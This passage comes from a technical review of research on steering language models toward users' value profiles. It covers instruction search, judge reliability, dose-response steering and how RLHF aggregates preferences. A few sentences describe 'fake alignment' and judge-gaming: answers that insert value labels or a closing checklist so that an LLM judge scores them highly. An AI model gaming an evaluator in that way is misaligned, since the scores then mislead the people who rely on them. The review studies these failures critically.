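Answer probabilities aren't available for many commercial models, so PICACO draws ten fresh answers under each instruction and measures how similar they are to the ones in the pool. Because of this extra sampling, a full run can require 1.5 million generated answers, which Jiang and colleagues estimate would cost about $250 with GPT-3.5-Turbo. That is affordable for one set of values that many people will use, but not for a separate run for each user's values.

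### PICACO against simpler prompts

Two of the methods in the comparison help show where the improvement comes from. URIAL combines a fixed, human-written instruction with sample conversations, without searching for a better instruction. OPRO, from *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2023), searches by repeatedly showing a model earlier instructions with their scores, asking for new ones, and scoring those. Jiang and colleagues had OPRO score instructions by the value terms alone, without the copying penalty or the pools of answers.

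| Model and set | No instruction | Plain instruction | URIAL | OPRO | PICACO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, Confucian | 3.411 | 3.306 | 3.622 | 3.713 | 3.788 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, liberal | 2.661 | 2.728 | 3.030 | 2.961 | 3.135 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, eight values | 3.891 | 4.082 | 4.097 | 4.286 | 4.257 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Confucian | 3.288 | 3.164 | 3.530 | 3.437 | 3.471 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, liberal | 2.671 | 2.653 | 3.030 | 2.925 | 2.987 |
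| Llama-3.1-8B, eight values | 3.978 | 3.977 | 4.085 | 4.114 | 4.110 |
| Gemini-1.5-Flash, Confucian | 3.440 | 3.842 | 3.708 | 3.764 | 3.785 |
| Gemini-1.5-Flash, liberal | 2.720 | 2.923 | 2.976 | 3.011 | 3.247 |
| Gemini-1.5-Flash, eight values | 3.884 | 3.934 | 4.248 | 4.303 | 4.317 |

PICACO nearly always scored close to the top. Across the five sets and three models, it scored highest in 7 of 15 cases and tied for first in one. OPRO was slightly ahead on the eight-value set for GPT-3.5-Turbo and Llama, and URIAL was ahead on both Schwartz sets for Llama.

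Much of the improvement over a plain instruction doesn't require a search. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, URIAL achieved about two-thirds of PICACO's gain on the Confucian set and three-quarters on the liberal set. URIAL's instruction also asks for detailed and engaging answers, so the sample conversations may not account for all of its gain. URIAL did poorly on 72 tasks from another benchmark, which included creative writing and replies to online threads. Its Confucian score there was 2.648, below the 3.491 that GPT-3.5-Turbo achieved without any instruction, while PICACO scored 3.598.

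PICACO's lead over OPRO is small. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, it was statistically significant on both Schwartz sets, but the effect sizes were only 0.23 and 0.17 standard deviations. These tests account for chance differences between questions, but not for the possibility that the search produces a better or worse instruction each time it runs. One of the paper's experiments suggests that this variation could be larger than the lead. Removing the baseline term lowered the Confucian score by 0.097, more than PICACO's 0.075 lead over OPRO on that set, although the term as printed is the same for every candidate instruction and shouldn't affect which one the search selects.

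The paper also appears to swap OPRO with another baseline, Modular Pluralism, which combines comments from several models, in one of its tables. For the Schwartz sets, the detailed scores listed for OPRO match the overall scores listed for Modular Pluralism, and vice versa. If the error is in the overall scores, OPRO's Confucian score for GPT-3.5-Turbo is 3.567, lower than URIAL's. PICACO ranks first on the Confucian set either way.

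*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026), a study of whether models act on the values they state, also gives little reason to assume that an automatic search will beat a carefully written prompt. In its tests using GPT-4o-mini, prompts written by experts did better than prompts from an automatic optimiser on one task and equally well on another.

### Checking the judge

Three human raters scored a random 10% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers on the Schwartz sets for five of the methods. Their scores agreed closely with GPT-4o's, with a Krippendorff's alpha (where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) of 0.93 on the Confucian set and 0.88 on the liberal set. They also ranked PICACO first on both sets, scoring it 3.674 to OPRO's 3.585 on the Confucian set and 3.186 to Modular Pluralism's 3.145 on the liberal set. Because the raters followed nearly the same scoring instructions as GPT-4o,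 their agreement shows that GPT-4o applies the rubric much as people do, but users might still want something that the rubric doesn't measure.

A second judge, DeepSeek-V3.1, rated the reasoning prompt much more favorably than GPT-4o did. It scored GPT-3.5-Turbo's Confucian answers at 3.691 with reasoning and 3.700 with PICACO. For Gemini-1.5-Flash, it ranked reasoning first on both Schwartz sets, well ahead of PICACO. The human raters, who saw only GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers, gave the reasoning prompt 2.928 on the Confucian set, close to GPT-4o's 3.034. The human ratings support GPT-4o's low score, but DeepSeek-V3.1's scores show that changing the judge can reverse the conclusion about fake alignment.

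### More values

Jiang and colleagues asked for two, four, six and eight of the helpfulness and harmlessness values in one prompt. Overall scores tended to fall as the number rose. PICACO kept a larger gain over no instruction than the plain instruction or Modular Pluralism did, and its scores were more even across the values. Guo and colleagues likewise found that prompted models had higher error with five Schwartz values than with one.

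Adding values also changes which values the model has to express. Without any instruction, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 4.912 for coherence and only 1.350 for complexity, so the average depends heavily on which values a set includes. In *Instruction Capacity*, Kutomanov (2026) similarly criticizes tests with ordinary instructions because they don't separate the number of instructions from their difficulty. He instead used unrelated rules of the same form, each replacing one word with another in a meaningless text. GPT-4o mini could apply about 37 of these rules at once with 95% accuracy. GPT-3.5-Turbo is an older model, but four values is far fewer, so the difficulty with values probably comes less from remembering the list than from working out what each value implies for the question.

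With more typical instructions, performance falls much sooner. Kutomanov cites a benchmark that added one to five constraints, such as on content and style, and nearly all of the 13 models tested did worse with five than with one. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) describes this decline as robust and repeatedly replicated. In *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), the share of answers that satisfied every instruction fell steadily as the number of instructions rose to ten. With ten instructions, an LLM judge put that share at 0.657, while a program that checked the answers directly put it at 0.213. No program can check whether an answer reflects benevolence, so value studies have to rely on judges. The gap might be smaller for values, since that paper used rules about keywords, character counts and formatting, and language models are often poor at counting characters.

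### Newer models

The three models in the main comparison are old, and the bottleneck seems to weaken in better ones. The plain instruction worked much better with OpenAI's o4-mini, which reasons before it answers, than with GPT-3.5-Turbo or Llama. On the Confucian set, GPT-4o-mini with the plain instruction scored 3.764, almost as high as GPT-3.5-Turbo with PICACO, so switching to a somewhat newer model helped about as much as PICACO's search.

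PICACO still improved o4-mini's scores more than OPRO or the plain instruction did. The instruction it found is a checklist that tells the model to acknowledge the user's feelings, cite a relevant norm, refer to a custom or proverb, suggest safeguards against two risks, and end with a list that labels how the answer addressed each value. This closing list makes the values easy for a judge to find, but it may not be useful to someone asking for advice.

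Researchers testing models from 2026 mostly prompt for one value or one side at a time. In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) put ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, in situations where two Schwartz values conflict, such as security and self-direction in a proposal for mass surveillance. The models answered as a stakeholder on one side or the other, or without a role. In 93 of 100 combinations of model and value, the value scored highest with a role that favoured it, lower without a role and lowest with an opposing role. GPT-5.6 Sol followed this order for all ten values. Current models can favour either side on request, but this doesn't show that they can give weight to both in one answer.

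Other recent work has similar limits. *Teaching Values to Machines* (2026) gives each model a single dominant value, and the steering test in *VALUEFLOW* (2026) covers ten models from 2025 or earlier, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. *Model vs. User* (Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a real conflict by steering the assistant towards one value while the user pushes for an opposing one. The side that matched the assistant's initial leaning often won, and steering that looked successful at first often faded or reversed after a few turns. PICACO's tests used single answers, so they can't show whether its instructions keep working in a longer conversation.

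### Values that conflict

Jiang and colleagues designed PICACO for values that don't conflict. The values in each of their Schwartz sets are neighbours on the circle of values, so they are relatively easy to reconcile. They tried two opposed pairs, tradition with hedonism and self-direction with conformity, but only as illustrations.

One of these illustrations shows how a model can avoid a conflict between values by changing what one of them means. GPT-3.5-Turbo had to complete "When I am perseverant, I..." in a way that reflected self-direction and conformity. With PICACO's instruction, it described a self-directed approach to challenges that also shows "conformity to the principles of diligence and persistence". But conformity in Schwartz's sense means restraint towards other people and their norms, and someone can be diligent while ignoring both. With the plain instruction, the model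 named the two values more bluntly but did mention respecting other people's norms and expectations.

An appendix sketches how PICACO could handle severe conflicts. It splits each value into a part that it shares with the other value and a part that conflicts, and gives the new objective

TC(shared parts) + λ × Δ

where Δ is the same kind of expression for the conflicting parts. With a positive λ, the search tries to cover both sides and may settle on a compromise. With λ at zero or below, it ignores or penalises the conflicting parts and looks only for common ground. For security and stimulation, the suggested common ground is the need to feel capable in dealing with the world.

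Neither setting allows one value to take priority over another. In the disagreement about cosmetic surgery for minors, one person needs an answer that puts self-direction above security, and the other needs the reverse. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a trained component could weight each value to suit the context, but this would require more training data. They report no experiments with either extension.

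## Asking for a value at a chosen strength

Someone whose value profile puts security at 5 will let hardly anything override it, while someone at 4 will sometimes put another value first. This difference is hard to express in a prompt. Words such as "quite" and "very" don't specify an exact strength, and a number helps only if the model links each level to a way of answering. The right change also depends on the model's default behavior. To reach 4, a model that stresses safety in most answers has to stress it less, while one that rarely mentions safety has to stress it more. When no other value competes with security, both people may well want the same answer.

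If prompting gave graded control, each one-point increase in the requested level of security would make answers express somewhat more security and leave the other values unchanged. Researchers call the relation between requested and expressed strength a dose-response curve, a term from medicine, and a prompt that can only turn security on or off doesn't produce one.

### Overshooting and side effects

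*A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) tested requests for different amounts of change in a text's reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. These aren't values, but formulas can measure them, so no LLM judge is needed. The models rewrote existing texts in response to 2,048 requests, each naming three of the four features. Each feature had a scale from 0 to 1, and the prompt used "slightly" for changes below 0.2, "much" for changes above 0.5, and no modifier in between.

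Let z₀ be the original text's scores, z* the requested scores and ẑ the scores of the rewritten text. The steering error is the distance between z* and ẑ, which Chang and colleagues split into two parts:

miscalibration = error along the requested direction / distance from z₀ to z*

side effects = error at right angles to that direction / distance from z₀ to ẑ

Suppose a text has a difficulty of 0.3 and a formality of 0.4, and the user wants a difficulty of 0.7 with no change in formality. The model returns a text with a difficulty of 0.6 and a formality of 0.7. Difficulty rose by 0.3 instead of the requested 0.4, so miscalibration is 0.1 / 0.4, or 0.25. The side-effect score is the unrequested 0.3 rise in formality divided by the total distance the text moved, which is 0.3 / 0.42, or about 0.71.

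That is close to the median of 0.718 for Llama-3.3-70B, which had the fewest side effects of the Llama models. Larger models were better calibrated, and median miscalibration fell from 0.667 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.455 for the 70B version, but side effects hardly improved. Because each request named three features, the side-effect score also counts changes to those features in the wrong proportions. This matters for value profiles, which largely describe how strong each value is relative to the others.

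The models had more trouble with requests for combinations of traits that are uncommon in text. Difficult texts are often formal, and Llama-3.3-70B tended to make a text more formal when asked only to make it harder to read. Its median error was 0.404 when asked to move difficulty and formality in the same direction and 0.535 when asked to move them in opposite directions. Similarly, if texts that stress tradition usually stress conformity too, a request for one without the other might be harder to meet. The unintended change in the second value would be spillover, the equivalent of a side effect.

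Better prompt wording improved calibration but did little to reduce side effects. For Llama-3.1-8B, adding specific editing instructions and removing a ban on other changes lowered median miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444. Giving the strength on a scale from 1 to 10 helped only a little. Chang and colleagues grouped both requested and actual changes into the ranges the modifiers stood for, so the models didn't lose points for missing an exact number they hadn't been given. The models could still have understood "slightly" differently from the researchers.

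### Where the model starts

A model can also be easier to steer toward one side of a trait than toward the other. Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, tested this with personality traits, political views, ethical positions and attitudes related to AI risk. They put statements expressing one side of a trait into the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's message. For conscientiousness, the prompt might say that the model abides by the principle "It's important to do a thorough job in your work." The model then answered yes or no when asked whether it would make other statements about the same trait.

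The number of statements, k, is the dose. From the answers, the researchers estimated a distribution p for the model's default behaviour and p_k for its behaviour with k statements. They compared these with p⁺, the distribution for a model that always answers in the trait's favour, and p⁻, the distribution for one that always answers against it. The steerability index in the positive direction is

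index = [W(p, p⁺) − W(p_k, p⁺)] / W(p⁺, p⁻)

where W is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. The index is 0 if the statements change nothing and negative if they push the model the wrong way. The negative index uses p⁻ in the same way.

With a single statement, all six models moved further in the negative direction than in the positive direction on personality traits. Their indices ranged from 0.07 to 0.23 in the positive direction and, in absolute value, from 0.19 to 0.66 in the negative direction. Averaged over all the traits, Llama-3-8B's indices were 0.22 in the positive direction and 0.56 in the negative.

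The published asymmetry could come from the models' resistance to positive steering or from their starting points, because the index combines the two. Suppose a model gives agreeable answers 80% of the time, and prompts can raise this to 90% or lower it to 40%. If each distribution is treated as a single number, the indices are 0.1 and 0.4. But the model had only 20 points of room above its default and 80 below, so the prompts moved it half the available distance in both directions. Miehling and colleagues describe the index as relative to the available room, although the formula divides by the full range.

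More statements usually shifted a model's answers further, but the effect levelled off after fewer statements in the more capable models. For some models, particularly Microsoft's Phi-3-medium, adding statements sometimes reduced the effect. The number of statements is therefore a poor way to set a strength. In one example, Llama-3-8B wrote that it loved to "stir the pot" after a single statement about ignoring other people's needs. GPT-4o rated the answer it gave after three hostile statements as even less agreeable, but no answer in the example resembled that of a mildly disagreeable person.

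### Measuring strength by ranking

Yes-or-no questions can't show how strongly a written answer expresses a value. In *VALUEFLOW*, a team at Seoul National University extended the idea of steerable pluralism to cover strength. Given a question x and a set of values aᵢ with requested strengths λᵢ, a model is steerable if its answer y satisfies

I(y | x, aᵢ) ≈ λᵢ for every i

where I measures how strongly the answer expresses a value. The scale runs from −10 (strong opposition) through 0 (neutral) to 10 (strong support). Unlike the 1-to-5 scale that Guo and colleagues gave their judge, it puts an answer that leaves a value out near the middle, clearly apart from one that argues against it. The definition doesn't say how close the two sides have to be.

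The obvious way to measure I is to ask an LLM judge for a number. To test this, the team had several models rate 10,000 texts per Schwartz value on a scale from −10 to 10, then compared the ratings with scores derived from rankings of the same texts.

| | Direct rating | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Average variance between judges | 12.6 | 2.1 |
| Average gap between highest and lowest score | 7.1 | 2.8 |
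| Texts on which the sign flips between judges | 48% | 29% |
| Average change when the prompt is reworded | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Agreement with human labels on the sign | 82.5% | 86.8% |
| Agreement with human labels on the order of two texts | 77.4% | 84.2% |

When judges rated texts directly, they disagreed on whether a text supported or opposed the value in nearly half of all cases. Judges seem to agree much better about which of two texts more strongly supports a value than about how strongly either one does. With ranking, they still disagreed on whether the text supported or opposed the value for 29% of texts, perhaps because many of them have little to do with the value.

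The fall in variance probably overstates the improvement. To put ranking scores on the scale, the team divides each one by the most extreme score for the same value, which pulls most texts towards zero and shrinks the differences between judges. The rescaling can't explain the better agreement with human labels on the order of two texts.

To turn rankings into numbers, the team uses the Plackett-Luce model. It gives each text i a hidden strength θᵢ and treats a ranking as a series of choices, where the chance of choosing a text next is

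e^θᵢ / (sum of e^θ over all texts not yet chosen)

If three texts A, B and C have strengths 2, 1 and 0 for benevolence, the chance that a judge puts A first is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72 + 1), or 67%. The chance that B then comes before C is 2.72 / (2.72 + 1), or 73%. The ranking A, B, C therefore has a probability of about 49%, while the reverse has only 2%. In practice the strengths are unknown, so a computer searches for the ones that make the observed rankings most likely. The search can handle occasional contradictions, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, which pull the three strengths closer together.

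The team built a database of reference texts this way, mostly from comparisons of two texts at a time. For benevolence, "Rescuing people from concentration camps" scores 8.5, and a text about not helping an old lady up scores −7.5. To score a new answer, a judge model (Google's Gemma-3-27B) ranks it three times, each time among a different set of five reference texts spread across the scale. The reference scores stay fixed, so only the answer's strength has to be estimated. If the reference texts score −8, −4, 0, 4 and 8, and the answer always ranks between the top two, its estimated strength is about 6 before a final adjustment to the scale.

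The scores in the database differed from human ratings by 1.4 points on average, while direct ratings by four language models differed by 2.1 to 4.2 points. Five profile levels spread evenly from −10 to 10 would be 5 points apart, so an error of 1.4 points should usually be small enough to tell level 4 from level 5. In a separate test, people sorted texts into six bands of strength. The evaluator assigned the same band 61% of the time and was within one band 87% of the time.

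A bigger problem for value profiles is that each value has its own scale. The team fits the strengths separately for each value and warns against comparing scores across values. The scores can show that one answer expresses more security than another, but an answer that scores 7 for security and 5 for universalism doesn't necessarily give security more weight.

### How ten models responded

The steering study in *VALUEFLOW* used 500 questions and 32 values from four theories: Schwartz's values, moral foundations theory (which explains moral judgments through concerns such as care, fairness and authority), the philosopher W. D. Ross's list of basic duties, and human rights. The prompts told the model it was a person who "strongly values", "slightly values", "slightly rejects" or "strongly rejects" something. No prompt described someone who finds a value unimportant, which is what a low score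 in a value profile means.

Phi-4 and Claude Sonnet 4 moved least, especially when the prompt told them to reject a value. Qwen3, GPT-4.1, gpt-oss and Mistral 3.1 moved moderately, while Grok 4, Gemma 3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4 moved a lot in both directions. Other prompts replaced the description with three texts from the database, chosen for their strength, that the user had supposedly written or agreed with. With these prompts, the models kept roughly the same order, but their answers were less extreme.

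The effect also depended on the value. Support for hedonism and most rights rose reliably on request but hardly fell. Support for security mostly fell, because it was already strong in the models' default answers and had little room to rise. Conformity barely moved either way. These values were not consistently easier to steer down than up, unlike the personality traits Miehling and colleagues studied. The default level of support seems to explain some of the difference between values, but not why hedonism hardly fell.

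Some of the resistance may come from the wording. In a follow-up test, models told to reject conformity still gave answers that supported it, with an average score of 4.7. When the prompts instead told them to reject conformity's two components, following rules and avoiding upsetting others, the average fell to −1.7. For benevolence, the same change made little difference (−3.3 versus −3.7). The models could argue against conformity, but the word or its general definition didn't get them to do so.

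Refusals are another reason why negative steering fails. Models refused most often when asked to play someone who "strongly rejects" a value, and rarely when the request was positive. In one example, the model has to play someone who strongly rejects the well-being of people close to them, and decide whether to give up a luxury to donate to charity. Claude refused because the role could normalise harmful attitudes. Phi-4 answered, but suggested splitting the money between the charity and the luxury. Neither model expressed much opposition to benevolence, but a developer would have to fix the two failures differently. Few real users would ask for this role, so a refusal here is weak evidence of how the model would treat someone who ranks benevolence low.

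The size of a shift can also be misleading. The models moved about as far on questions barely related to the requested value as on closely related ones. The team suggests that the models find reasons to bring in the value even when the question hardly involves it. Some of these answers could be the fake alignment that Jiang and colleagues describe, and *VALUEFLOW*'s ranking does not correct for it.

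The effect of a prompt also wears off over a long conversation. The team gave Gemma 3 and Qwen3 a strong instruction for or against benevolence at the start of a 100-turn conversation and didn't repeat it. Both models drifted back towards neutral, slightly faster after the instruction against benevolence. A prompt that produces the right strength in the first answer may therefore be too weak later in the conversation.

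### When several values have a strength

A profile sets strengths for several values at once. For pairs of similar values, such as self-direction and stimulation, the effects roughly added up, and asking models to value the first strongly and the second slightly gave a different balance from asking for the reverse. With opposed values, models tended to follow one request but not the other. When told to strongly reject both conformity and hedonism, they often clearly lowered one and left the other almost unchanged or raised it slightly.

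The team then assigned the strengths 2, 1, 1, −1 and −2 to five values in different orders. The value assigned 2 largely determined the result. Negative requests usually weakened a value without turning the answer against it, particularly if the value was close to the dominant one. For example, with universalism at 2 and benevolence at −2, benevolence ended up near neutral. Conformity sometimes fell when universalism was at 2, even though the prompt asked for slightly more conformity.

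Because of this strong-anchor dominance, the values that a model neglects under the instruction bottleneck are often the ones with weaker or negative requests. For someone with Security 5, Universalism 4 and Self-direction 2, the answer would probably make security prominent and lose much of the difference between the other two. Reflecting only the top priority may be enough for some questions, but not when the second and third priorities together should outweigh it.

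One of the team's examples used a profile that strongly values pleasure, slightly values achievement and power, slightly rejects independent thought and strongly rejects excitement. All six models shown chose to keep the luxury instead of donating, mainly for the pleasure. Several also discussed each of the other values. Mistral 3.1 wrote that sacrificing something for a greater cause didn't suit it because it rejected excitement and independent action, although neither value has much to do with giving to charity. The strong preference for pleasure would have been enough to produce this choice, so the example can't show whether the other four strengths affected it.

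Value profiles can still be useful without precise control. The team built profiles for 22 demographic groups from 5% of the OpinionQA survey data, then used them in prompts to predict each group's most common answer. They compared these prompts with one that named only the group.

| Model | Group name only | Value profile |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 56.6% | 59.1% |
| Phi-4 | 51.2% | 55.7% |
| GLM-4-32B | 56.8% | 59.1% |

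Accuracy rose most for Phi-4 on religious groups, from 44.5% to 57.4%. But Phi-4 became worse at predicting groups defined by region (60.3% to 57.2%), education (57.5% to 56.2%) and income (55.3% to 52.5%), and GLM-4 lost accuracy on region, education, ideology and party. The profiles also contained information from each group's own answers, which the comparison prompt lacked. No test used the same profiles without the strengths, so the gains may come from telling the model which values matter to a group, not how much they matter.

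### Choosing the closest answer

A developer can have a model score several finished answers and choose the one that best fits the chosen strength, instead of asking it to write an answer at that strength. In *Steerable Pluralism*, Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025) call their version few-shot comparative regression. "Few-shot" means the prompt contains a few solved examples, and "regression" means the model predicts a number. The model scores the answers on one attribute at a time, such as care or authority.

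1. The prompt defines the attribute and shows five similar questions with scored answers, chosen so that every level of the scale appears.
2. The model reads all the candidate answers together, writes a reason for each score and then gives the score.
3. Once every attribute has scores, a formula selects the answer with the smallest Euclidean distance to the target.

Suppose the target is care 0.8 and authority 0.2. Answer A scores 1.0 and 0.7, and answer B scores 0.6 and 0.3. A's distance from the target is √(0.2² + 0.5²) = 0.54, and B's is √(0.2² + 0.1²) = 0.22, so B is the better match under the formula. A prompt that just asked for a caring answer might well have produced A.

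Adams and colleagues adapted two datasets for their tests. The Moral Integrity Corpus (MIC) contains questions from Reddit with chatbot answers, which they scored on six moral foundations. HelpSteer2 contains pairs of answers that people rated for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A method succeeds if it picks the answer whose human labels are closest to the target. The main alternative was to describe the target in the prompt and let the model choose. The table shows accuracy on a random sample of targets, each of which included anywhere from one attribute to all of them.

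| Dataset and model | Target described in the prompt | Comparative regression |
|---|---|---|
| MIC, Llama-3.2-3B | 55.1% | 58.1% |
| MIC, Llama-3.3-70B | 54.8% | 58.9% |
| HelpSteer2, Llama-3.2-3B | 52.0% | 59.0% |
| HelpSteer2, Llama-3.3-70B | 57.2% | 68.4% |

Guessing gets 50% on HelpSteer2, so most of these results are modest. Both methods did worse as the target included more attributes. On HelpSteer2, describing the target in the prompt was no better than guessing once all five attributes were included, while comparative regression stayed above chance throughout. Kaleido, a model trained to judge how values apply to a situation, was barely better than guessing for any number of attributes. Two other baselines, a model choosing freely and a reward model, averaged near chance because they favoured answers with high scores whatever the target was.

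The solved examples alone don't explain the advantage. When Adams and colleagues added examples of correct choices to the prompt that described the target, accuracy changed by between −2.6 and +0.3 points. Splitting the task seems to matter more. The model scores one attribute at a time, and a formula does the weighing, which is difficult for language models. The scores also don't depend on the target, so a developer can calculate them once and reuse them for users with different profiles.

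The larger model helped much more on HelpSteer2 than on MIC, perhaps because of how the MIC labels work. Three annotators each linked an answer to a moral rule and recorded whether the answer agreed with it. The label is the sum of their judgments, so the highest score for care means that all three thought the answer agreed with a rule about care, not that it expresses care very strongly. MIC is therefore better evidence about choosing between combinations of values than about matching a chosen strength.

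Choosing also works only if one of the candidates is close to the target. The datasets supplied the candidates here, but a chat product would have to generate them. Chang and colleagues did this for their rewriting task, sampling several versions and keeping the one with the lowest error. With four versions, Llama-3.1-8B reached a median error of 0.404, better than GPT-4.1's 0.429 with a single attempt. The small model can therefore produce good rewrites, but it rarely does so on the first attempt. Each further doubling of the number of versions lowered the error by at most 0.031. For values, the selection would also depend on a fallible judge, and choosing the best of many answers tends to favour those the judge has scored too highly.

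Chang and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to make good rewrites more likely on the first attempt. In a simpler test with two features, this cut Llama-3.1-8B's average error from 0.300 to 0.119, compared with 0.210 for the best of 128 versions from the untrained model. Side effects didn't fall, but this comparison favored the untrained model because it returned 13% of the texts unchanged, and an unchanged text has no side effects.

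## What training on pooled preferences averages away

A reward model that pools many raters' choices between answers gives an answer the same score for every user. When raters disagree, the score is a compromise that can ignore how much each side cares. Developers usually train on people's choices because no formula measures how well an answer reflects someone's values. Chang and colleagues could train a model to rewrite texts more precisely because formulas do measure features such as length.

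### One reward for two groups

Standard RLHF uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives the chance that a rater chooses x over y as σ(r(x) − r(y)), where r is the reward and σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−t) is the logistic function. A reward difference of 0 gives a 50% chance, 2 gives 88% and 4 gives 98%.

Suppose the raters fall into two groups, and the data don't show who belongs to which.

| | Share of raters | Utility of x minus utility of y | Chance of choosing x |
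|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 60% | 2 | 88.1% |
| Minority | 40% | −4 | 1.8% |
| Pooled | 100% | −0.4 on average | 53.6% |

The fitted reward for x must exceed the reward for y by log(0.536 / 0.464), or about 0.14, to match the pooled 53.6%. The reward model therefore gives x the higher reward, although y's average utility is 0.4 higher.

Pooled choices hardly reflect how strongly the minority feels, because the logistic curve flattens for strong preferences. These raters already choose y 98% of the time, so caring more can hardly change their choices. If they valued y over x by 8 instead of 4, the average preference would favour y by 2.0, but the pooled chance of choosing x would only fall to 52.9%. If every rater preferred x by just 0.14, the pooled data would look the same as in the original example.

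Averaging also treats a point of utility as meaning the same for everyone. Consistent choices are the only sign of strong feelings here, but some raters may be consistent just because they read more carefully.

Reinforcement learning then turns the small gap in reward into a large gap in how often the model writes each answer. With the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, the ideal result gives each answer a probability proportional to its original probability times e^(k × reward), where k is larger when the penalty is weaker. If the model was equally likely to write x or y at first, it writes x 81% of the time at k = 10 and over 99.9% at k = 50. By then it almost always gives the answer that the minority strongly dislikes, although settling on y would fail the majority.

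### Ranking by Borda count

With more than two answers, the fitted rewards follow a voting rule. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that they rank answers by Borda count, which is an answer's average chance of winning against the others:

Borda(a) = average over b of P(a chosen over b)

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. At the best fit, each answer's predicted average win rate equals its actual one:

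Borda(a) = average over b of σ(r(a) − r(b))

The right-hand side increases with r(a), so an answer with a higher Borda count must have a higher reward. The 2023 proof assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random and a reward model that can assign any score to any answer. Real reward models generalise from sparse data, so their rankings match the Borda ranking only approximately.

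Suppose 60% of raters rank no restriction on cosmetic surgery for minors first, then a waiting period, then a ban. The other 40% rank a waiting period first, then a ban, then no restriction.

| Answer | Against no restriction | Against waiting period | Against ban | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |
| Waiting period | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 |
| Ban | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 |

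The waiting period gets the highest reward, although most raters prefer no restriction. It may be a sensible compromise, since nobody ranks it last. The usual criticism of Borda count, which Halpern and colleagues also discuss, is that it favours bland answers over distinctive ones that divide people.

The winner also depends on seemingly technical choices. Many developers replace split votes with the majority's choice before fitting the reward model. Halpern and colleagues point out that this produces a different voting rule, Copeland's, which counts how many head-to-head contests an answer wins. The no-restriction answer comes first under that rule. It also comes first under Borda count if a ban is not among the candidates, or if the candidates include four wordings of the no-restriction answer that raters like equally (0.54 against 0.52 for the waiting period). Language models easily produce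 such near-copies. Raters could also change the result by misreporting their preferences. If the majority falsely ranked the waiting period last, the majority's favourite would win.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that ranking answers by Borda count generally gives the same order as ranking them by average utility when disagreement follows the same distribution for every answer and is independent between answers. The rankings differ when a few people need something that most find slightly annoying. In their hypothetical example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most raters come from richer families. These raters would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students, so training removes information that a minority badly needs. They also proved that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average utility from pooled comparisons, even with unlimited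 data.

### Arrow's and Sen's theorems

Other voting rules have problems of their own. Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applies the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem to RLHF. With three or more answers, no rule that turns every possible set of individual rankings into a collective ranking can meet all of these conditions:

- If everyone prefers one answer to another, so does the collective ranking.
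- The collective order of two answers depends only on how people rank those two.
- The collective ranking has no cycles.
- No single person always decides.

Borda count breaks the second condition, because leaving out the ban changed the order of the other two answers. Arrow's theorem therefore means that developers have to give up at least one condition, not that RLHF makes one rater a dictator. Mishra recommends that developers disclose which voting rule they use.

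In Mishra's example, 30% of raters rank three answers 1, 2, 3, another 45% rank them 2, 3, 1, and the remaining 25% rank them 3, 1, 2. Answer 2 has the most first places, but answer 1 wins a run-off between the top two (the paper swaps the two winners). The majorities also form a cycle. 55% prefer 1 to 2, 75% prefer 2 to 3, and 70% prefer 3 to 1. No set of rewards can represent this cycle, because 1 would have to score higher than 2, 2 higher than 3, and 3 higher than 1. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that cycles become almost certain as the number of raters grows. That result must depend on how much preferences vary, since raters who all agree never produce a cycle.

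Mishra also uses a theorem by Amartya Sen, which shows that no rule can always respect unanimous preferences and let at least two people each decide a private matter. In Mishra's example, the possible answers are that a political party is fascist, that it isn't, and that the matter is complicated. The first rater ranks them "complicated", "fascist", "not fascist" and may decide between "complicated" and "fascist". The second ranks them "not fascist", "complicated", "fascist" and may decide between "not fascist" and "complicated". These rankings don't produce the conflict Mishra claims, because the raters' choices rule out "fascist" and "complicated", and neither is better for both raters than the remaining answer, "not fascist". There would be a conflict if the second rater ranked the answers "fascist", "not fascist", "complicated" and decided between the last two. The raters' choices would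 still leave only "not fascist", but both raters would prefer "fascist".

Mishra concludes that RLHF can't align a model with everyone, and recommends models for particular groups. But Sen's theorem is less of an obstacle if users receive separate answers, because a model can then respect every private preference as long as users care only about their own answers. The conflict returns when people also care about what the model tells others.

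### How much average utility training can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how far preference training can fall short of the best average outcome. They define distortion as the worst case, over all possible populations, of

best achievable average utility / average utility after training

Each user assigns every answer x a utility u(x) between 0 and 1, and chooses x over y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))). β is the same for all users and sets how reliably they choose the answer they value more.

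The two-group example fits this model with β = 4. The majority gives x a utility of 0.5 and y a utility of 0, while the minority gives x a utility of 0 and y a utility of 1. The average utilities are 0.3 for x and 0.4 for y, so a model that always writes x has a ratio of 0.4/0.3, or about 1.33.

Other populations can be much worse. If each user provides one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

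(β / 2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

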